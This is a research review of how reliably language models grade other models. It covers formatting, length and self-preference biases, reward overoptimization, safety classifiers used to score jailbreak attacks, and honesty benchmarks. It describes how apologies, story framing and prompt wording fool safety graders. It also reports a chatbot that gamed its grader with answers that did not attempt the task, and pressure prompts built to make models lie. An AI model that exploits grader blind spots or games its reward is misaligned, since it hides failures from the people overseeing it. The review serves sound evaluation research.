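Graders might be right to prefer markdown if it makes answers easier to read. To check, Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the style pairs, and on average they chose the markdown version 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four graders chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is so small that the gap between 57% and 73% might be due to chance, but the gap between 57% and 97% almost certainly isn't. The prediction that surface features move scores holds for most of these graders, but not for GPT-4o.

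The direction of the length bias also varies. Claude slightly preferred shorter answers, which may be chance in a sample of 50 pairs, but it clearly did not share Llama's preference for padding. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found no length bias in one of four graders. When graders do have a length bias, it usually favours long answers, whereas ADEM's favoured short ones. The research on dialogue metrics therefore gave good reason to test for length effects but did not reliably predict their direction.

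All five graders could recognise when length was useful. When Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, they preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases.

Soumik found a position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, of at most 0.04, but measured it on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. When Claude judged real MT-Bench answers in both orders, and any disagreement between its two verdicts was recorded as a tie, 33% of pairs were ties. A better prompt cut this to 13%, which suggests that many of the original ties came from verdicts that changed with the order.

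### Self-preference

A grader shows self-preference if it rates answers more favourably because it wrote them. A high win rate for its own answers doesn't prove self-preference, since a strong model's answers may really be better. Researchers have separated self-preference from real differences in quality in several ways, with different results.

#### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models each answer 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose its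 own answer both times.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of these pairs. As a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave it pairs of equally good answers by other models, and it chose one designated answer both times in 43% of them. The difference of 31 percentage points is its estimated bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, so its estimated bias was −23 points.

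Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. Some of these models were poor graders in general, but among the 13 that could usually pick the better of two answers of very different quality, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points and four disfavoured them by more than 8. Models that wrote better answers did not grade more fairly.

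The baseline corrects for indecision but probably not for style. A grader that favors bullet points and uses them heavily will choose its own answers unusually often, even if it would treat the same formatting from another model identically. The baseline can't capture this because its designated answers have bullet points no more often than their rivals. The "equal" pairs may also differ in quality, since the two scoring models' ratings correlated at only 0.66. Some of the measured bias may therefore reflect style or real quality instead of authorship.

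#### Replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions on which the grader's own answer was worse than a rival's. A grader that votes for its own answer in these cases may be showing self-preference, or it may be bad at grading questions it can't answer. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the grader's answer with an equally poor one from another model.

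On AlpacaEval, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 39% of being better. It gave other models' inferior answers about 32%, so only 7 points could be self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, ordinary grading error accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. After accounting for that error, however, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

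#### Labels, recognition and current models

Telling a grader who wrote an answer can by itself create a bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task with no correct answer to reduce interference from quality differences. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a response as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had written it. Removing model names before grading is an easy precaution.

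Hiding which model wrote an answer may not prevent self-preference if the grader can tell from the text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted when graders checked answers against a list of criteria. It was stronger for outputs that a grader identified as its own, particularly in programming. Familiar wording, measured by perplexity, did not fully explain it. However, recognition isn't necessarily the cause, because recognisable answers may also have more of the features the grader favours.

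The most recent result, from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), is less favourable to graders. Eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ranked one another's answers to medical questions. Each ranked its own answers higher than the other graders did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. This measure also counts repeated errors as self-preference. For example, a model that wrongly classes a drug as safe will recommend it in an answer and then mark the recommendation as correct when grading. Roytburg and colleagues' control would remove much of the effect of these errors, but a developer who uses a model to grade itself gets an inflated score whether the cause is repeated errors or self-preference.

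The dialogue record gives little precedent for any of this, and none of the six predictions covers it. The closest case is BLM, which used Blenderbot's own language model but still scored human replies above Blenderbot's.

### Training on the grader's score

Deriu and colleagues' chatbots had shown how badly a learned metric can fail as a training target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how this kind of failure develops in larger language models. The study replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model, a network that outputs a quality score. It trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then used their scores to train a language model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose at first, then declined as training moved the language model further from its starting point.

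*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the equation for the curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and loses the whole gain by the time d reaches 7.4. A smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d, but any positive β produces a peak. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

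Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold grader, trained smaller Qwen3 graders to imitate it, and then used those graders to train three chatbots. The smaller graders imitated the gold grader well on ordinary answers, and the largest one that scored without first writing out its reasoning had an alpha of 0.88 with it.

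When such graders supplied the training signal, most of the chatbots eventually reached the maximum score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Penalizing chatbots for moving away from the original, as developers commonly do, didn't prevent it either.

Graders that reasoned before scoring did not reliably solve the problem, even though the chatbots' gold scores kept rising. One of these chatbots won about 90% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions with answers that did not attempt the task. The researchers discovered this by reading the outputs, which the gold grader had scored highly. A second model grader is therefore a weak check on the first, at least when both can make the same mistake.

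Agreement on ordinary answers didn't predict which graders would be useful for training. A 14-billion-parameter grader with a rubric had an alpha of 0.90 with the gold grader, and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader had 0.86. Gold scores fell in training with the 14-billion-parameter grader but rose with the reasoning grader. These results support the third prediction, although the evidence would be stronger with human ratings instead of gold scores.

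Ordinary training can produce a milder version of the same gap. Feuer and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and its Arena-Hard score rose from 18.0 to 40.8. On tests with known answers, its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, its instruction-following score barely changed, and its knowledge score fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The model improved in some respects, but much less than one would expect from the grader's score.

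### Corrections tested against human labels

Good evidence supports correcting for length, which made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate without weakening its agreement with human votes. Soumik tested other corrections on single pairs of answers. The most successful, called "combined" in the table, had the grader score five criteria and reason step by step, then judge the pair again with the answers swapped. If the two verdicts differed, the result counted as a tie. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human or reference label.

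| Grader | MT-Bench, basic prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, basic prompt | LLMBar, combined | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 53.5 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 | 83.5 |

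The MT-Bench gains for Claude and Gemini Flash are large and remain significant after allowing for the 20 comparisons Soumik made. With the right prompt, the cheaper Gemini model matched people better than the more expensive graders did. But the same method made three graders worse on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. A tie is always wrong on LLMBar, so discarding verdicts that change with the order of the answers loses some correct ones. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning was safer and helped Claude most.

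With the combined method, Claude's bias towards markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73, even though its agreement with people improved by 11.5 points. Reasoning alone lowered that bias to 0.49, which is still large. Soumik's simplest advice is to give all answers the same formatting before grading them.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%. Step-by-step reasoning was not a dependable remedy, since Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes increased self-preference, especially in Qwen models.

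Another approach adjusts several graders' scores towards their consensus. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the spread between graders by up to 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human judgments by 24.7%. The weakest graders caught up with the best. Like averaging the dialogue metrics, this should help with self-preference, which differs between graders, but not with preferences that most graders share, such as the one for markdown.

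## Safety: graders facing unfamiliar models and attacks

A helpfulness grader usually compares two answers, while a safety grader more often labels a single response harmful or harmless. Developers then report the share labelled harmful. Safety evaluations often use attacks that make models produce strange text, so they are a severe test of the first prediction, that graders agree less with people about outputs unlike those in their validation sets.

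### From a verdict to an attack success rate

A typical test starts with a list of requests that a model ought to refuse. HarmBench, a widely used list, has 400, in categories from cybercrime to copyright. Researchers send each request either unchanged or through a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training. The grader then reads the original request and the response from the model under attack, called the victim model, and decides whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the grader labels the response harmful.

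A false positive (a harmless response that the grader flags) makes the attack look stronger than it is, and a false negative (a harmful response that the grader passes) makes the victim model look safer than it is. Many attacks try each request repeatedly, and researchers normally count the attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses.

### Why early graders overcounted

Many early graders counted any response that didn't explicitly refuse as a successful attack. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack based on translation. When Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

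They then had five people rate each of 1,361 responses from four victim models, took the median rating, and rescaled it to run from 0 (harmless) to 1. The table shows how some of the graders they tested compare with these human ratings. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between each grader's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the human ranking.

| Grader | Average score minus human score | Correlation with human ranking of attacks |
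|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier harmfulness prompt | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench's own classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Searching for refusal phrases did worse than a random ranking would on average. Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks damage a model's abilities, and tested this by running 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained to undo its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any difference between attacks had to come from the quality of its answers. The attacks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to get the worst answers from Dolphin and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

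The grader that Souly and colleagues designed, StrongREJECT, therefore scores usefulness as well as willingness:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 0.25 for being specific and 0.5 for being convincing scores 0.375. Incoherent text scores close to 0, as a refusal does. A convincing answer may still be deliberately false, which a grader can't detect from the text alone. The prompted version runs on a general model such as GPT-4o mini. The fine-tuned version is a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, trained to imitate the prompted one.

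### 6,642 flagged responses

The fine-tuned version did well in its own validation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) used it to choose which responses people should label, and the labels showed how differently it behaved on other data.

The researchers tested 100 HarmBench requests on four victim models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B) using five types of attack (direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR). They kept only responses that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5. People rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a plain refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz rated the rest. In a check of 90 of the labellers' assignments, the two groups agreed 95% of the time on whether a response was harmful.

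People judged 1,437 of the responses harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The paper swaps these percentages, but the counts fit its report that ratings became rarer from 1 to 5. So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were false alarms. The labellers' definition of harm doesn't explain them, because it was looser than the one StrongREJECT is supposed to apply. They counted a response as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would never work, whereas StrongREJECT is supposed to require specific and convincing information.

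### How repeated sampling multiplies false alarms

Even rare errors add up when an attack generates enormous numbers of harmless responses. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts at each request. Suppose a grader wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless responses. If its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless samples is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 4.9% for 10 samples, 39% for 100 and 99.3% for 1,000. An attack that never worked would then have a reported success rate of about 99% if it made 1,000 attempts per request and one flag counted as success.

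Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because responses to the same request resemble one another. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of the responses to one in ten requests and none of the responses to the others. Its overall false positive rate is still 0.5%, but after 1,000 samples per request, only 10% of requests will have a false alarm. The damage therefore depends on how the errors are spread across requests, which the overall false positive rate doesn't show.

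*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, one flag gives a 22% chance that the model produced a harmful response. Five flags raise the chance to 71%, and ten to 92%. As a simple correction for grader error, the paper also multiplies each attack's success rate by the grader's precision. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last.

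### Four graders on a balanced set

The researchers next tested four other graders, all specialised for safety: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled responses, selected so that half were harmful within every combination of attack and victim model and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders averaged 57% accuracy according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also varied with the victim model. With direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

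A badly chosen cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" can make a good grader look poor. To rule this out, the researchers calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a cut-off. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful response scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

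On Llama's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no cut-off would have made it reliable. The AUROC was lowest for GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a grader's verdicts as feedback, and highest for GCG, which doesn't. This order fits the third prediction, that optimising for a grader's score makes the score a worse measure, but two values are weak evidence.

Using four graders did not solve the problem. On several requests, the graders were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. They also tended to get the same responses wrong. One grader was right on 54% of all responses, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. If its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have been right on about 54% of those responses too.

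#### What the filter left out

These results cover only the hard cases among a victim model's responses. Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had scored as safe, most of which were probably refusals. Every harmless response in the test had already fooled one grader, so graders with similar faults were likely to fail on it too. If 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals that a grader always labels correctly, and it is right on 57% of the 100 hard cases that remain, its overall accuracy is 95.7%. A validation set full of refusals would therefore make the grader look excellent despite its poor accuracy on hard cases.

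Accuracy on hard cases matters more for an attack success rate, because a refusal that every grader recognises never counts as a success. But a developer using another grader has to deal with that grader's flags, which may be right more or less often than StrongREJECT's. The filter also removed any harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, so the study can't show how many successful attacks go unnoticed.

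As a partial remedy, the researchers offer the 41 requests on which the graders did best, with an average accuracy of 70%. They chose these requests using the same labels, so accuracy on new responses may well be lower. A benchmark limited to easily graded requests could also leave out subtle harms such as propaganda.

The study doesn't isolate unfamiliarity as the cause of the errors. ADEM's developers tried to do that by leaving one chatbot at a time out of the metric's training data. Dialogue research also offers a more direct test. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to detect offensive messages, using internet comments and messages written by crowdworkers. On three test sets of similar messages, one classifier had F1 scores of 85, 91 and 80 out of 100. It scored 61 on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots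 into offensive replies. About 36% of the messages in that test were offensive, so flagging every message would have scored 53.

Adding conversations of the new kind to a larger classifier's training data raised the score to 81. Size alone had made no difference on this test. Nearly all of the gain remained when the classifier saw only one message at a time, so it came mainly from training on provoked conversations rather than from reading the context. Xu and colleagues also warned against evaluating a chatbot with the same classifier that filters its replies, since the chatbot would then appear perfectly safe.

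### Apologies and storytelling

Graders can also misjudge familiar content because of its wording. Models often apologise when they refuse, so an apology is a sign of a safe response in most data. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added apologies to responses that didn't refuse. In one example, a model had written the tweets a user wanted about "chemtrails" being real, and the altered version put "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before the same tweets.

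They asked 11 graders which version was safer. With GPT-4 Turbo as grader, the apologetic version's share of wins exceeded the original's by 97 percentage points. A widely quoted figure of 98% comes from this one grader's comparison of nearly identical texts. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus almost always recognised a tie.

In a second test, closer to normal use, the graders compared responses from two different models, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 points. Changing the order of the responses had a larger effect, of up to 29 points. Rewriting responses to be longer changed win rates by no more than 2 points, so the length bias of many helpfulness graders hardly appeared.

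Agreement with people was not a reliable guide to a grader's robustness. The 11 graders matched the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Larger models always agreed with the majority more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently less sensitive to wording. A jury of three graders, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was more robust than most single graders. It was still sensitive to apologies, which is unsurprising because 9 of the 11 graders favoured them in the first test.

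Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant assumed that adding an apology doesn't change how safe a response is, and didn't have people rate the altered versions. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories, and then collected new human labels for the rewritten versions. These matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows how four specialised graders handled the stories.

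| Grader | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage is based on 50 responses, so the small changes mean little. However, HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the 50 harmful originals. It also flagged fewer harmless responses when they were written as stories, so the style seems to have made it more lenient in general. Half of the 100 responses in each set were harmful, but it flagged 55 originals and 39 stories. A model that tends to answer in narrative form could therefore look safer than it is.

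This is good evidence for the second prediction, that surface features change scores, though the size and direction of the effect depend on the grader. Bullet points barely affected any of the four graders. Deliberate tampering did far more damage. One kind made WildGuard, the most accurate of the four on the original responses, miss every harmful response.

### The wording of the prompt and the meaning of "safe"

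General-purpose models need a grading prompt, and its wording is another source of error. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to all 400 HarmBench requests with each one. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labelled harmful ranged from 13% to 38%. Two prompts that differed only in phrasing gave 13% and 33%. The stricter one called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist" and the other called it an expert in AI safety assessment, but Zhang did not test whether that phrase caused the difference.

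Most of the variation came from copyright requests, for which the harmful rate varied by 40 points across the 12 prompts. It varied by no more than about 5 points in any other category, including chemical and biological weapons. Copyright accounts for a quarter of the requests, and it is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The variation is therefore more a reason to distrust HarmBench's overall rate than evidence that Claude can't recognise dangerous instructions. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which prompt was most accurate.

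DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped ranks depending on the prompt's wording. This fits the fourth prediction, that graders are less reliable when systems are close in quality.

A developer may also want to change the definition of harm, for example because a medical service should discuss drug doses that a children's tutor should not. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and specialised graders. The graders could learn from new information in the prompt, but were unlikely to change a verdict when the context or definition departed from their built-in notion of safety. Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that graders can respond to irrelevant wording and ignore a developer's instructions about what counts as harm.

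Graders also differ in what they treat as safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, from May 2026, had six general models answer six yes-or-no questions about GPT-4o mini's responses to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, and the other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and political misuse. The table gives the graders' agreement in English on four of the questions, first as raw agreement and then as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

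| Question about the response | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% / 0.40 | 95.5% / 0.90 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% / −0.04 | 92.0% / 0.60 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% / 0.13 | 80.6% / 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% / 0.19 | 53.8% / 0.03 |

The graders agreed well about refusals of overtly harmful requests, where the evidence is explicit in the text. On the safety of regulated advice, their raw agreement was 74%, but this was no better than chance. Much of this may be due to Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. If five graders always answered "safe" and a sixth always answered "unsafe", 67% of pairs would agree, but alpha would be about −0.2. A majority vote would hide this disagreement by discarding Haiku's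 labels, which some regulators might agree with. Without human labels, we can't tell from the study which grader was right.

Agreement on the safety of responses to overtly harmful requests also varied by language. It was about 0.6 in English, French and Arabic, but 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. One grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled a response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, citing missing warnings that the English version also lacked. The translations came from Google Translate, so translation errors may explain some of the inconsistency.

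### Where safety graders match people

Some of the evidence from 2026 is favourable. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to grade 15 models that write out their reasoning before answering. The graders scored both the reasoning and the answer from 1 to 5 on 20 principles, such as physical harm and privacy. Three people scored 80 of the same texts. For whether a final answer seriously violated a principle, the average kappa was 0.74 between a grader and a person and 0.68 between two people. For reasoning, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62.

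The graders gain no advantage from averaged human ratings in this comparison, but easy cases probably raise both figures. Most of the 20 principles don't apply to a given text, and it is obvious, for example, that an answer about poison doesn't violate copyright. The sample was also small, so the graders' lead could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, as graders in the in-car and MSI-Bench studies had on other tasks.

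Even a grader that judges harm correctly can mislead someone who chooses a model only for low harm. Li and colleagues tried to make a model safer by changing its internal activity in several ways. One version cut the share of unsafe outputs by 65 percentage points on a sample of 20 prompts, more than any other, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found repetitive or off-topic text. Such text may well be harmless, so the score was not necessarily wrong. They rejected the version because the model had become useless.

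This study found kappas above 0.7 while *A Coin Flip for Safety* found near-chance accuracy, probably in large part because the researchers chose texts differently. Li and colleagues balanced their sample across categories defined by the graders' own scores, so it included texts with both high and low scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only responses that StrongREJECT scored highly, then tested whether other graders could find the mistakes among them.

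HarmBench's classifier offers a check on this explanation because two of the studies tested it on sets that were half harmful. It correctly graded 83% of the original responses that Eiras and colleagues used, which came from a standard collection for comparing graders. In the other study, its accuracy on the filtered responses to direct prompting was 45% for one victim model and 58% for another. The grader was the same and guessing would have scored 50% in both studies, so the drop must come from the responses or from how people labelled them. Some of the 83% may reflect familiarity, since the standard collection includes examples from HarmBench.

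The choice of texts may not explain the whole contrast, because the graders also differed. Li and colleagues used recent general-purpose models, while HarmBench's classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, from 2023. Running current models on the 6,642 responses, whose labels are public, would show how much of the problem remains with better graders.

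## Honesty: what a grader cannot see in the text

A lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence. A grader may be able to check the sentence against the facts, but honesty depends on what the speaker believes, which the text rarely shows.

Suppose a charity asks a chatbot for a leaflet, and the chatbot writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. This is true, since the rate was 11.4% according to Ren and colleagues, who include this fact in their MASK benchmark. If the chatbot says about 11% whenever someone asks it neutrally, the statement is also honest. If it consistently says 3% when asked neutrally, but wrote "above 5%" because the charity wanted an alarming number, the statement is dishonest even though it is true.

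| What the chatbot believes | It writes "above 5%" | It writes "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| The rate was above 5% | True and honest | False and dishonest |
| The rate was below 5% | True but dishonest | False but honest |

A grader that checks facts can tell the columns of this table apart, but not the rows.

### TruthfulQA's trained grader

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was designed to measure truthfulness, using 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

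Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore get a perfect score, even if it could have answered them all. GenericBot, which replied "I don't know" to every question, had scored well on sensibleness for a similar reason. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a person with internet access.

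People provided all of those scores. To make later evaluations cheaper, Lin and colleagues also trained a grader, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. It takes a question and an answer and outputs "true" or "false". Its training data contained about 6,900 reference answers, some true and some false, and about 15,500 model answers with human labels.

GPT-judge matched the human labels 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training. In one test, it was trained only on answers from the GPT families and still matched 90% of the labels on answers from UnifiedQA, a differently built model with a very different style. This result counts against the prediction that agreement falls on unfamiliar systems, although ADEM did much worse when its developers left out one source of replies.

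These figures don't show how well GPT-judge would check answers to new questions, though. The answers came from a new model, but the questions were the same 817, and GPT-judge had been trained on labelled answers to them. It mostly had to recognise a familiar fact or myth in new words, which is an easier task.

GPT-judge was 89.5% accurate on the human participant's answers. A program that always output "true" would have been 94% accurate, because 94% of those answers were true. Depending on how many of GPT-judge's errors were true answers marked false, its estimate of the person's truthfulness could have been anywhere from 83.5% to 95.5%.

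Answers from newer models are more like the human ones. In 2021, larger models tended to be less truthful because they had learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly. Ren and colleagues report that this trend reversed in still larger models, and that most leading models now do well on such tests. When nearly all the answers are true, a grader that is right 90% of the time isn't accurate enough to tell the models apart. The higher scores also are not evidence that the models are more honest.

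### Grading against a reference answer

Many factual tests give the grader a correct answer. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember long tasks, the grader receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judges whether the model's answer is right. On 300 answers from GPT-5.2, the grader agreed with human labels 92.67% of the time. A single reference works well when a question has one right answer and the grader can recognise a paraphrase, but it was a poor guide for scoring conversation, where many replies are acceptable.

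Graders can also do well on longer technical answers. For *QuArch* (2025), a test of computer architecture knowledge, 11 experts marked 925 written answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus on 89.41% of them. The paper reports 90.92% agreement between experts, but that figure appears to treat only "correct" versus "incorrect" as disagreement, so the true rate may be lower.

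Agreement was much lower in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. The chatbot retrieves passages from policy documents before it replies. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning whether the retrieved passages supported it. Its weighted kappa with human raters was 0.40 for groundedness but only 0.14 for correctness. It also gave higher correctness scores than the raters did, averaging 1.44 against their 1.24.

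The grader had the retrieved passages in its prompt, so it could check groundedness by comparing the reply with them. A reply can match its passages and still be wrong, for example if the chatbot retrieved the wrong rule. That may be why the grader rated correctness too highly.

### Questions the grader cannot answer

Without a reference, a grader has to rely on its own knowledge. Suppose a grader and a chatbot both know the answers to the same 70 of 100 questions and share misconceptions about 20 others. If the grader passes every answer that matches its own, the chatbot will score 90%. With correct reference answers, it would score 70%.

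Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *No Free Labels* by collecting human labels for 1,200 model responses, including answers to a new set of finance questions. Graders performed poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a high-quality reference answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with the human labels. It also reduced self-preference, as one would expect if a grader otherwise uses its own answer as the standard.

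*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested three models on the Polish examination for members of the chamber that hears public procurement appeals. They scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another model graded the written work, its marks differed substantially from the human examiners'.

The problem is worst for new models, which may be more accurate than the grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

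A grader with a perfect reference answer could identify every false statement and still not know which were lies.

### MASK asks for the belief separately

MASK addresses this by questioning the model more than once. Each of its 1,500 examples is built on a proposition with one blank, such as whether the 2020 poverty rate was or was not above 5%. People wrote a pressure prompt for each example to give the model a reason to state something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of pressure prompt, including ones that ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or stand by a falsehood it has told.

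The model also answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, the model answers two more questions about related details. MASK counts the model as having a belief only if these answers are consistent.

The grader reads each response and reports only which value the response asserts, "was" or "was not" in this example, or neither. "Some people say" counts as neither. An ordinary program then compares the values to decide whether the model lied. If the model's press release asserts "was not" and its neutral answers all assert "was", the program records a lie. Ren and colleagues considered having the grader compare the responses directly but found that unreliable.

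To check this procedure, the researchers labelled every graded step by hand for 150 examples and recalculated the results. The final label stayed the same in 86.4% of cases, with a sampling error of about five points either way. The grader may read single responses more accurately than 86.4% suggests, because each result depends on several readings. For example, if a result depended on four readings, each right 96% of the time, and any mistake changed it, the result would be right 85% of the time.

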